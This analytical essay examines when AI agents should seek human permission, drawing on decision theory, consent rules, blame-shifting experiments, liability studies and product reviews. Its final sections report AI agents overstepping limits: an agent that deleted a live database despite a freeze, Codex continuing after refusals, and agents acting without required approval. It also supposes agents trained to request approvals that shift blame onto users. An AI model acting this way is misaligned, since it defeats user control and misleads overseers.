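Formal models of permission queries predate language-model agents. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses the example of a robot that has to reach a switch and turn it off. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and the others involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it knows it may change, those it knows it may not, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group unchanged unless the user says it may change them.

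Asking about everything would exhaust the user, so the robot first rules out questions about features that the best plan would leave unchanged whatever the user permits. This removes one box and one door, leaving the carpet, two other boxes and another door as possible questions.

If the robot may interrupt only once and ask about only a few features, it chooses by *minimax regret*. For each possible question, it calculates the most by which a different question could have turned out better. It then asks the question for which that amount, the maximum regret, is smallest. Suppose an agent could ask about only one of two folders, holding 40 and 30 gigabytes. It would ask about the larger, because at worst the owner keeps that folder and would have given up the other, a regret of 30. Asking about the smaller folder risks a regret of 40. This method needs no probabilities, so it suits an agent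 that doesn't yet know its user.

In simulations with ten randomly placed carpets, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and took less time. A 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with robots that have no plan they know to be safe. The goal is to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

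The goal in the 2018 paper is for agents to change only what the user has explicitly permitted. But its model assumes the user already has a complete list of permitted changes, and the robot asks to learn what is on it, so every query is a case of "Am I allowed to?" If the robot became sure that the carpet was on the list, it would walk across it without asking, despite being under a hard constraint. So forbidding unpermitted actions is not enough to make an agent ask when it is already certain. The constraint has to depend on what the user has granted, rather than on what the agent believes the user would accept.

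### Several people with authority

A shared disk may need more than one yes. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, proposes a rule for decisions that affect several people. Each affected person *i* has a stake *s*ᵢ, a number for how much the decision exposes them to its consequences, and a consent value *k*ᵢ of 1 or 0. The decision is authorized if

Σ *s*ᵢ*k*ᵢ ≥ θ Σ *s*ᵢ

The axiom is that no one should be bound by a commitment they didn't authorize, which requires a threshold θ of 1. Lower thresholds represent majority and supermajority rules, which Farzulla treats as departures from the axiom.

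An agent could use the rule to decide which actions the ledger permits and work out the value of each question from that, but the rule itself doesn't determine when to ask. Suppose three housemates have stakes of 50, 30 and 20 in an old archive, and the first has agreed to delete it. With θ at 0.6, a yes from either of the others is enough, so the agent has a reason to ask whichever is more likely to agree. Once one of them agrees, the other's permission has no value to the agent, although that housemate may still know something useful. With θ at 1, the agent has to ask both.

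Farzulla acknowledges that the rule counts reluctant and enthusiastic consent equally, that unanimity may be impossible to get, and that people can exaggerate their stakes to gain influence. If unanimity is required, the size of a stake makes no difference, since a housemate with a stake of 1 can block a deletion as easily as one with a stake of 50. With a lower threshold, two housemates could outvote the third about the third's own photos. Farzulla's answer is to exclude protected rights from the decision before anyone adds up the stakes, but the rule doesn't specify what those rights are.

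The result also depends on how the agent counts people who don't reply. Treating silence as consent gives the highest possible total, and treating it as refusal gives the lowest. If everyone must agree, one unanswered message prevents a verified yes.

### When nobody answers in time

Even with one owner, a request is worth little if a reply is unlikely to come in time. If the owner has a 20% chance of answering before the agent has to decide, requesting a permission worth 10 is worth only 2, before subtracting the drawbacks of asking. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposed design for company AI systems, lets each organization choose whether an unanswered request ends the operation or puts it on hold. Either way the agent does nothing further, which is fine only if waiting is harmless.

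In the earlier example, the owner is on a long flight and their disk is about to fill up and ruin a recording. The agent could save the recording by moving the backups to another drive. An agent with no permission to move files would let the recording fail. If the recording is worth 200, an agent with a soft penalty of 5 would move the files and accept the penalty, which is what most owners would want. Tang and colleagues' rule for intervening doesn't help here, because it applies only when doing nothing passes the test for severe losses.

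One fix is to record the exception in the ledger beforehand. Some medical record systems do this with a "break-the-glass" procedure. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes one for when a patient's explicit consent is unavailable. The procedure requires verified evidence of an emergency, releases only the records relevant to that emergency, and allows every override to be audited. Similarly, a laptop's owner could say, "If the disk is about to fill up and you can't reach me, move things but don't delete anything." The constraint remains hard, since the agent is using a permission the owner gave. Farzulla would also accept a lower threshold in an emergency, as long as the record states the reason, when the exception expires, and any later approval or remedy.

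Nobody can list every emergency, though, so for unlisted ones a designer might choose a very large penalty over an absolute rule. A penalty of 100 would stop the agent from deleting backups for a gain of 10, but let it save a recording worth 200. It would also let the agent act when it wrongly estimated that 200 was at stake. Which mistake is worse depends on how far the designer trusts the agent's estimates. If the agent is prone to false alarms, the designer should probably keep the absolute rule, at least for actions the agent can't undo.

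### Standing permissions and expiry dates

An owner can avoid most of these delays by granting a *standing permission* in advance. It covers a class of future actions, so the agent asks only about those outside it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent with a limit of $10,000 per order. Orders within the limit need no new grant of authority, but the system still checks each one. Its approval of a particular order can become outdated even while the standing permission remains.

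*SkillGuard* (2026), a security system for the add-on skills that agents use, proposes a smaller change. When a sensitive request comes up, the user can choose "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Deny". Choosing "Allow this session" stops repeated prompts for the same kind of action but keeps the original limits on what the skill can access.

People may be reluctant to commit themselves in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Some approved every action separately. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but 114 of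 the 140 rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. After counting the time spent setting the rules, Yan found no reliable time saving. People with rules also let through more actions that went beyond the assigned task, mostly by approving them when prompted. One simulated day is a short test, and the setup time would matter less over months of use.

Standing permissions also go out of date. Suppose the agent deletes one old backup a month, and each month there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the owner starts to need the old backups but forgets to withdraw the permission. An unwanted deletion loses 90, so every month since the owner last answered adds an expected loss of 0.09 to the next deletion. If the permission lasts *m* months and renewing it costs 1, the average monthly cost is

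0.045(*m* − 1) + 1/*m*

The total loss is 1 with monthly renewal, about 0.38 with renewal every five months, and about 1.08 with renewal every two years. The expiry date also makes the agent ask when it is confident that nothing has changed, when it would otherwise be least likely to check. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, found mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for revoking it or letting it lapse.

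The ledger has to record use as well as expiry. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two others, each with a limit of one. Neither exceeds its limit, but together they may buy two. A single agent can make the same mistake if a purchase times out and it tries again, not knowing that the first order went through. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent reserve its share of the limit before each purchase, and keep it reserved until it learns whether the purchase went through.

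### Why unclear scope brings information questions back

A broad permission lets an agent ask fewer questions only if the agent can tell what the permission covers. "Delete old backups" might or might not include a disk image from last spring, or a folder that a housemate put on the laptop. Before using the permission, the agent has to work out what the owner has already allowed, which is a question of fact.

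In practice, the hard part is often knowing what the user has authorized. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied three programming agents that use a language model to approve or block actions in place of the user. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved it. Of 143 actions that went beyond the intended scope, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help.

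Wrongful approvals fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, depending on the agent, when a sentence stating the scope was added. The checkers also blocked a smaller share of legitimate actions. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary users would write them. But it does suggest that a checker can't enforce a boundary unless someone states it.

It isn't obvious how to apply a hard constraint when the agent is 96% sure that a permission covers an action. Moral philosophers face the same problem with absolute prohibitions. If any doubt rules out an action, the agent can hardly do anything, because it can almost always imagine a reading of the instruction that excludes the next step. Allowing actions when the doubt is below a threshold is more practical, but small risks add up. If each of forty deletions independently has a 4% chance of falling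 outside the permission, the chance that at least one does is about 80%, even though each deletion passes a 5% threshold.

The better response is to resolve the doubt, which the agent can often do without asking the owner. Zhou and Zhang distinguish resolving a choice within a grant from expanding the grant. If a user has allowed an agent to send a report to the partner company's contact, the agent can use a trusted directory to establish that the contact is Alice. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't authorize the agent to do so, because the grant never included Bob. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test for agents in companies, uses pairs of situations that look identical until the agent checks the deciding record. The same request is authorized in one and forbidden in the other, so an agent that skips the check can be right by luck in the first but commits a violation in the second.

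The value-of-information formula applies again, with *p* replaced by the probability that the permission covers the action. Suppose the agent is certain the owner wouldn't mind losing a folder, and thinks there is a 60% chance that an earlier written instruction covers it. Looking up the instruction subtracts 0.1 from the expected value, and asking the owner subtracts 1. If the agent only looks up the instruction, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 = 5.9. If it goes straight to the owner, the expected value is 10 − 1 = 9, because the owner's yes authorizes the deletion whatever the instruction says. The best option is to read the instruction first and ask the owner only if it doesn't cover the folder, which gives 10 − 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = 9.5.

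## Asking in order to share or shift responsibility

An agent that already has the facts and permission it needs to delete a laptop's backups may still have a reason to first ask the owner, "You're sure about this?" The owner's yes may affect who takes the blame if something goes wrong.

Someone may ask such a question to leave the decision with the person who is *accountable* for it, meaning the person who must answer for it and bear its consequences. For example, if the owner will have to explain missing records to a tax office, it makes sense for the owner to decide whether to run that risk. But the asker may instead want only to escape blame, whoever bears the consequences.

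Someone who cares about accountability will ask the person who must answer for the outcome, and will explain the risks clearly, because nobody can sensibly accept a risk they don't know about. Someone who wants to avoid blame can ask anyone able to take it, and does best by mentioning the risk without drawing much attention to it.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on people, and most of those experiments are about *delegation*, where someone hands over a whole choice. A request for approval hands over less, because the asker still proposes the action and the other person can only accept or refuse it.

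### Whom people punish for a delegated choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students into groups of four and gave each group 20 points, worth real money. One player, the "dictator", could split the points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the dictator and a second player and 1 each for two receivers. The dictator could also make the second player choose. Afterwards, one of the receivers could spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the other players. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure whom the receivers held responsible. In a separate version, the dictator could delegate the choice to a computerized die with a 40% chance of an unfair result.

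| Who or what made the unfair choice | Average deduction from the dictator | Average deduction from the second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| The second player, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| The die, after the dictator delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

Delegating to the second player cut the dictator's punishment by more than two-thirds. The second player was punished instead, by the same amount, so the total didn't fall. Delegating to a die also reduced the dictator's punishment, but by less.

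When the receivers could punish the players, 56% of dictators delegated, compared with only 17% when the receivers couldn't. The second player had no special skill or knowledge, so delegating couldn't have improved the decision. But dictators who delegated could expect to earn 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When other students played ten rounds in changing groups, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the receivers didn't punish dictators more for delegating as the rounds went on.

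Bartling and Fischbacher also propose measuring each player's responsibility by their share of the total increase in the probability of the bad outcome. For example, a receiver might think there is a 30% chance of an unfair split at the start, and a 40% chance once the dictator has delegated. If the second player then chooses the unfair split, the probability rises to 100%. The dictator caused 10 points of this 70-point increase and the second player caused 60, so the dictator has one-seventh of the responsibility. This measure explained the receivers' deductions better than measures based on unequal outcomes or on the players' intentions.

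The same calculation suggests that an approval should shift very little blame when the owner approves almost every request. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent will ask to delete a folder it should keep, and that the owner approves 99% of all requests. The request alone raises the probability of the bad deletion from about 10% to 99%. The owner's approval adds only the last percentage point, so the agent has about 99% of the responsibility.

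People don't always judge so precisely. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which a dictator could take money from an intermediary who would otherwise have shared it with someone else. Observers could punish the dictator, and they punished less when the dictator took all $10 from the intermediary, leaving nothing to share, than when the dictator kept it directly. So involving an intermediary can reduce punishment even when the intermediary has no power over the outcome.

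Delegation can also make the outcome worse. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this to the principal feeling less responsible for the result and the agent feeling that they are only carrying out orders. Both can therefore feel less responsible than one person would have felt deciding alone.

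Some firms sell protection from blame. Bartling and Fischbacher mention the McShane Group, which supplies temporary executives to companies in trouble. It advertised that these executives could make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so permanent leaders could take over without inheriting the resentment.

### Why people hand over choices

People also delegate decisions when they don't face a fine. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham ran seven experiments in which participants had to choose meals, hotels, investments or tasks. *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs*, the researchers' own summary in the Irish Times, reports that people were two to three times as likely to delegate when the options were unappealing and the choice affected somebody else.

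In one experiment, participants imagined booking a hotel for a business trip and could leave the choice to an office manager. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* reports that they delegated more when the room was for their boss than when it was for themselves, especially if the options were two-star hotels rather than five-star ones. In another experiment, some participants learned that the boss would know who had made the booking, and others that the boss wouldn't. Participants delegated more when the boss would know, so they were partly avoiding blame. But they also delegated more for a boss who wouldn't know than for themselves, apparently because they disliked feeling responsible for someone else's bad night.

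*With great power, comes great responsibility* (Steffel, 2016) describes an experiment in which people could pass a choice to a coworker who was or wasn't an expert. They preferred experts overall, but when all the options were unappealing they would delegate to anyone who could take the responsibility and blame, so a better decision wasn't their main aim. They delegated less if they would still be officially responsible for the result. They also avoided delegating to people of lower status, because they expected to get the blame anyway.

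People can also delegate a choice that affects nobody else in order to avoid regret. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams report eight experiments on difficult consumer choices. Participants expected to be disappointed by a bad outcome and to regret having chosen it, but only the expected regret led directly to delegation.

*Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2026) gives the clearest example of people paying to avoid a choice. Participants chose between two coin-toss lotteries. Both had the same prizes, but one paid for heads what the other paid for tails, so no skill or information could improve the choice. About half the participants agreed to pay 10 pence to use an earlier participant's choice. Saving effort doesn't fully explain this, because delegation was only about 7 percentage points lower in a follow-up where people had to make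 the choice themselves before they could replace it.

Freer and colleagues attribute this to "blame shifting", but they use the term broadly enough to include any reluctance to decide. Only the participants stood to lose money, so nobody else had a reason to blame them. The experiment is still a useful check on the value-of-information model, in which delegating this choice has zero value.

Groups offer similar protection. El Zein, Bahrami and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2019 that people make decisions collectively both to decide more accurately and to lighten the burden of individual responsibility. El Zein and Bahrami (2020) then tested the idea in two experiments that compared decisions people chose to make alone with decisions they chose to make in a group. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*.

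### Blame as a term in the decision

Suppose an IT technician is about to delete old backups to make room on a server. The technician has permission, and deleting them is the right decision. But there is a 5% chance that the server will fail before the next backup, in which case colleagues will lose work and want to know whose fault it was. A manager would certainly approve the deletion if asked, but knows nothing relevant to the decision that the technician doesn't.

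If the server fails, the technician takes 40 units of blame if they acted alone, but only 10 if the manager approved. Asking therefore reduces the technician's expected blame by 0.05 × (40 − 10) = 1.5. If the trouble of asking counts as 1, the technician has a net gain of 0.5.

The technician is a certain agent who already has permission, so the question has no value as information or as an authorization request. It is still worth asking, because blame adds a third benefit to the formula:

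net value of asking = value of information + value of permission + *q*(*B*₀ − *B*₁) − *c*

Here *q* is the probability of a bad outcome, *B*₀ is the asker's blame after acting alone, and *B*₁ is the asker's blame after an approval.

The trouble is that the 1.5 may not be a saving for anyone except the technician. Suppose the other 30 units of blame fall on the manager. That roughly matches what happened to Bartling and Fischbacher's second player. Suppose also that the manager bears the whole cost of the interruption:

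| What the technician does | Expected result for the technician | Expected result for the manager | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the backups without asking | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Asks first | −0.5 | −2.5 | −3 |

The technician gains 1.5 by asking, but the technician and manager together lose 1. Someone in the technician's position will therefore ask too often. If the technician bore the full cost of asking, they would benefit from it only when the chance of failure was above 1 in 30. If the manager bears nine-tenths of the cost, that threshold falls to 1 in 300. Many routine jobs carry a risk between those figures.

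A cautious manager may also refuse a deletion that is worth making for the company. Approving it brings an expected 1.5 in blame, and a manager who gets no credit for a tidy server has no benefit to offset that. Steffel told Northeastern University that people care more about avoiding blame for bad outcomes than about getting credit for good ones.

Being asked for a decision can burden a manager beyond the interruption. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, a reprinted article on studies of 2,478 people, asking someone to make a decision can damage the relationship in a way that asking for advice does not. In one experiment, 173 online workers each had a teammate who asked them either to make a decision or to advise on it. Those asked to decide were more likely to drop the teammate afterwards. People thought it unfair to be given a responsibility they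 saw as the other person's.

That sense of unfairness disappeared when the decision affected only the person asked to make it, and it was weaker when making the decision was part of that person's job. So a laptop's owner has less reason to resent a question about their own files than an on-call engineer has to resent a question about a stranger's. Both conditions usually hold when an agent asks the accountable person, but often neither does when it asks whoever can take the blame.

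One remedy is to prevent the asker from passing on blame. If the technician will lose 40 whether or not the manager approved, the blame term is zero, and the technician has a reason to ask only for information or permission. Steffel's participants behaved somewhat like this, delegating less when they would remain officially responsible. Another remedy is to charge the asker. When Freer and colleagues raised the price of delegating a coin-toss choice from 10 pence to £1, delegation fell by 17 percentage points. About a third of participants would still have paid, though, so a price alone may not stop people from asking in order to avoid blame.

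### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This person is usually the system's nearest human operator. The blame they take protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

An approval prompt can shift responsibility for a plan to the user, even though the agent chooses the plan, writes the description of it and decides when to show the prompt. The user may have only a few seconds and an "Allow" button. If the plan turns out badly, the record shows that a human approved it.

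Whether people would blame that human depends on how they divide responsibility between people and machines, which Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied in five experiments. Participants read about an AI system and a person whose combined actions led to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the blame of each from 0 to 100. The average ratings depended heavily on who had chosen to hack:

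| What happened in the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The person told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI told the person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the person to make money, and the person chose hacking | 94 | 25 |

People blamed the AI more than its user when the user set an innocent goal and the AI chose criminal means. When the user chose the means too, the user got most of the blame, even though the AI still did the hacking. But when a person did the hacking on an AI's instructions, the person got more blame than the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse orders but an AI has little freedom to do so.

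An AI that proposes a plan and gets the user's approval falls between these stories. The AI thought of the plan, as in the second row, but the user agreed to it, which makes the case more like the first row. If approval worked like an instruction, it would raise the user's blame from 50 towards 87 and lower the AI's from 74 towards 47. This is a guess, because none of the five experiments varied whether the AI asked first.

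Adding more parties also changed how much people blamed the user. In the version where the AI chose to hack, adding a developer who had skipped the security tests reduced the user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. Blame for the user then fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. A company could apparently change how much people blame its customers by describing its product differently.

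Other studies disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, and a farming experiment in which they blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. The figures from one story about bank fraud shouldn't be generalized to other situations.

### Where the blame goes when an AI cannot take it

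A court can't make an AI pay for harm, even if a participant in an experiment gives it 74 points of blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault for accidental harms involving AI. At first, they could assign fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

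About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases, which produced 97 verdicts with some fault for the AI. In 71 of those verdicts (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the user or the victim, which Nguyen and colleagues call *blame leakage*. One might have expected the deploying company to take over the AI's share, as an employer does for an employee.

Three jurors, for example, handled the same problem differently. Each had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One moved the AI's 15% to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion, which gave the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, so the company had less fault than when the AI had a share.

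The 73% figure includes proportional scaling as leakage, which is debatable because American courts often divide a missing party's share that way. Excluding scaling lowers the figure to 27%, which is still a good number of cases in which removing the AI made jurors harsher towards the people with the least control over its design.

In one case, which resembles the backup example, an AI deleted business data from a shared server after the man who managed the server had ignored two emails recommending backups. When jurors could not assign fault to the AI, they gave him an average of 41% of the fault for his own loss. An owner who approves an agent's deletion of their own files would be both user and victim, so any fault that shifted from the AI to either role would fall on the same person.

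Some jurors did think it mattered that nobody had been asked. One gave the AI 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another blamed the developer for failing to build in a rule against deleting data without asking, though the researchers left that juror out of their statistics for failing an attention check. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test a version in which the AI had asked, so neither of these 2026 studies compares an agent that asked with one that didn't. The jurors' comments suggest that asking would have reduced the blame on the AI or its developer, but they don't show by how much, or whether the person who said yes would have been blamed instead.

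### Can an AI agent carry blame?

People do blame AI systems. In Bartling and Fischbacher's dictator-game experiment, players who delegated the decision to a die kept more of the blame than players who delegated it to a person. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI that chose its own means more than they blamed its user, which suggests they treated the AI more like the person than the die.

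Blame can get compensation for a victim, discourage the same mistake, or make someone explain what they did. An AI agent has no money of its own, so a victim who needs a new hard disk, for example, has to seek compensation from someone else. The agent can produce an explanation, and its developer can retrain it to behave differently, but then the developer decides what changes and pays for it. Whether any of this could matter to the agent itself is an open question in philosophy.

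Nguyen and colleagues describe two legal approaches to holding a company responsible for its AI's share of the fault. The first treats the AI like an employee, whose employer takes on all of the employee's fault. In a Pennsylvania case about a human employee, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to the employee and 45% to the employer. The court added these together, and because the total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, the employer was liable for all the damages. The second approach treats the AI as a product. New European Union rules make companies strictly liable for defective AI products released from December 9, 2026, so victims won't have to prove negligence. No American state has a similar rule for AI.

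So when an agent's question shifts blame, the blame moves among developers, deployers, users and victims. This can happen even if the agent has no motive of its own. A company decides when its agent shows an approval prompt and what the prompt contains, and the company may be the one that saves 1.5 while its customer loses 2.5. Training could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. If users complain less about bad results they approved, and developers train the agent to reduce complaints, the agent will learn to ask for approvals that reduce complaints, whether or not they help the user.

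Nguyen and colleagues propose that careless deployers and users should be *jointly and severally liable*, which would let the victim collect the full damages from either. A wealthy deployer could then have to pay the user's share as well as its own, so it would gain less by shifting fault onto the user. The rule wouldn't help when fault shifts to the victim. In 23 of the 97 verdicts, some fault shifted to the victim and none to the user.

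### When sharing responsibility is worth a question

One respectable reason to share responsibility is that people who agree to a risk together can manage it together. In philosophy, a *joint commitment* is one that two or more parties make together and none can cancel alone. If the technician and the manager both commit to deleting the backups, the manager may postpone a risky software update until the next backup is finished, and neither can later treat the deletion as the other's mistake alone.

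An AI agent probably can't be a party to a joint commitment, because it would have to owe the other party something. The company operating the agent could be one if it accepted obligations when the customer gave approval. A prompt that commits the customer to the result without obligating the company is one-sided, even if it uses the word "we".

Another reason to ask is that a question leaves a record of who decided what. After a failure, the record can help the victim hold the right person responsible and help everyone else avoid a repeat. But this is often a better reason to keep a log than to ask. An agent that already has permission can record the instruction it relied on, the risk it estimated and why it went ahead, without interrupting anyone. The record also has to include facts that embarrass the asker. If it includes the owner's approval but omits the 5% risk the agent knew about,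 it mostly protects the agent's developer.

Approval can reduce the total blame as well as shift it. A manager who knowingly accepted a small risk may be less angry when it goes wrong than one who first hears of it after the server fails, and colleagues may be more forgiving if two people considered the risk. In the technician's case, acting alone leads to 40 units of blame if the server fails. If a shared decision led to fewer than 20 in total, the reduction in blame would outweigh the interruption, even after counting everyone's losses. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, delegating didn't reduce the total at all, but the receivers there were judging a selfish choice, not an honest risk that went badly.

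A designer who wants an agent to take blame into account should therefore count the approver's blame along with everybody else's. Moving blame from one party to another then adds nothing to the value of a question, so the agent has no reason to ask just to shift blame. It would still have a reason to ask when the owner will have to live with the result and would want to choose whether to risk it. That reason would remain even if the agent and its developer were held fully responsible whatever the owner said.

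## When a human's approval authorizes an action

Suppose the agent asks before deleting the laptop's old backups. A box appears with the command "rm -rf ~/Archive" and two buttons, "Allow" and "Deny". The owner, who is on a phone call, clicks "Allow". That click alone doesn't settle whether the owner authorized the deletion. The owner may not have understood the command, had the right to permit it, or had a practical way to refuse. By the time the agent runs the command, the folder may also contain files the owner never agreed to delete.

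### Knowing what the command will do

An owner who approves a command they can't understand has decided only to let the agent continue its work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about programming agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that could be made to. Problems with how users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the reported cases. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. In 80, users had allowed every action without a prompt because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

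People mostly post such reports after something has gone wrong, so the figures can't show how often a prompt works. They do give an idea of how serious the harm can be. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved some permanent loss.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. The user sees which files the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, and then keeps or discards the changes. Users don't need to know how to read commands to approve the list, because it shows the effects. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted the user less. Discarding changes can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

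### Standing and the freedom to refuse

A click shows that someone approved an action, but not that they had the authority to approve it. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides for programmers, recommends recording the approver's verified identity with each approval and separately checking whether the agent may request the action at all. For example, if a university bars its agent from publishing grades, a lecturer's click shouldn't be enough to lift the ban.

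A person can only refuse an action if the agent respects the refusal. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex then stopped asking and carried on, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, an agent told "don't open my password file" could still look for the password elsewhere, so the user could instead say "don't do anything that needs my password."

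The owner's freedom to refuse also depends on when the agent asks. If the agent copies half the owner's files to a new location before asking to delete the originals, a refusal leaves the disk in a mess. The owner can still refuse, but the agent has made that harder than if it had asked before starting.

### One action in one state

The UT Austin slides also say that an approval should cover one exact effect, "never a goal". In their main example, a program is ready to publish grades for 120 students. It describes what it will do, including the recipients and the scores, and computes a short code from that description. The lecturer's approval applies only to that code, expires after 15 minutes and works once. If a single score changes, the code changes and the program has to ask again. Just before acting, the program checks that the facts the lecturer relied on are still true.

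The slides contrast this with an incident in July 2025, when an agent on the programming platform Replit erased a live database. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent had working credentials, and no human saw the exact operation before it ran.

For the backups, the rule would catch a change the owner might easily forget. Suppose the owner approves deleting Archive at two o'clock, and at three a phone copies new photos into it. If the agent deletes the folder at four, it is acting on a real approval, but it also deletes photos the owner never agreed to lose.

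The slides require approval of an exact action, "never a goal," only for consequential effects outside the user's own workspace, such as sending email or publishing grades, so the agent doesn't have to ask about every step. They let an agent read files and make reversible local edits without asking, and they suggest two approvers for deleting data. Standing permissions can fit this scheme if they describe a class of actions that the owner can picture, such as "Delete installers older than a year." "Free up space" doesn't qualify because it describes only a result and leaves the agent to choose what to delete.

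### How products ask

Few systems meet all these conditions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users influence an agent's permissions, along with five commercial agents tried out in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposals try to save users effort. Six of these let users write rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from the user's request or its context, which amounts to relying on hypothetical consent. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

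The commercial agents mostly either asked very often or gave users little control. In ordinary chats, ChatGPT required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance. They found no permission settings for its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. Codex could have a language model review actions in place of the user, but this was off by default.

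Michael and Roesner found that Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting switched on. Claude said afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. The setting's name implied that Claude would ask first, although a draft does little harm and someone who asks for help with an email may well expect one. Michael and Roesner also found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, couldn't withdraw a session's access to a folder from within the app.

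A newer product comes closer to an exact approval. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in November, which lets an agent pay for things. Before each payment, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Purchases suit this kind of approval because a few familiar facts describe them fully, whereas a shell command that affects 300 files is much harder to summarize.

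### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, requires an assistant and its user to agree on the assistant's scope, including which goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. If the assistant needs to go beyond that scope, it must ask, even when the action seems to be in the user's best interest. This is a hard constraint, so it would apply even to an agent that was certain the action was right. Every scope also needs a time limit, after which the assistant must stop until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

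In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails so the user can recover them. The user has already authorized the deletion, so the assistant's question is meant to prevent a mistake. OpenAI also warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to say yes automatically.

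Claude Code's *auto mode* is a setting that replaces most permission prompts with an automated check. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check should treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. By default, the check has more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, turning off logs, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create.

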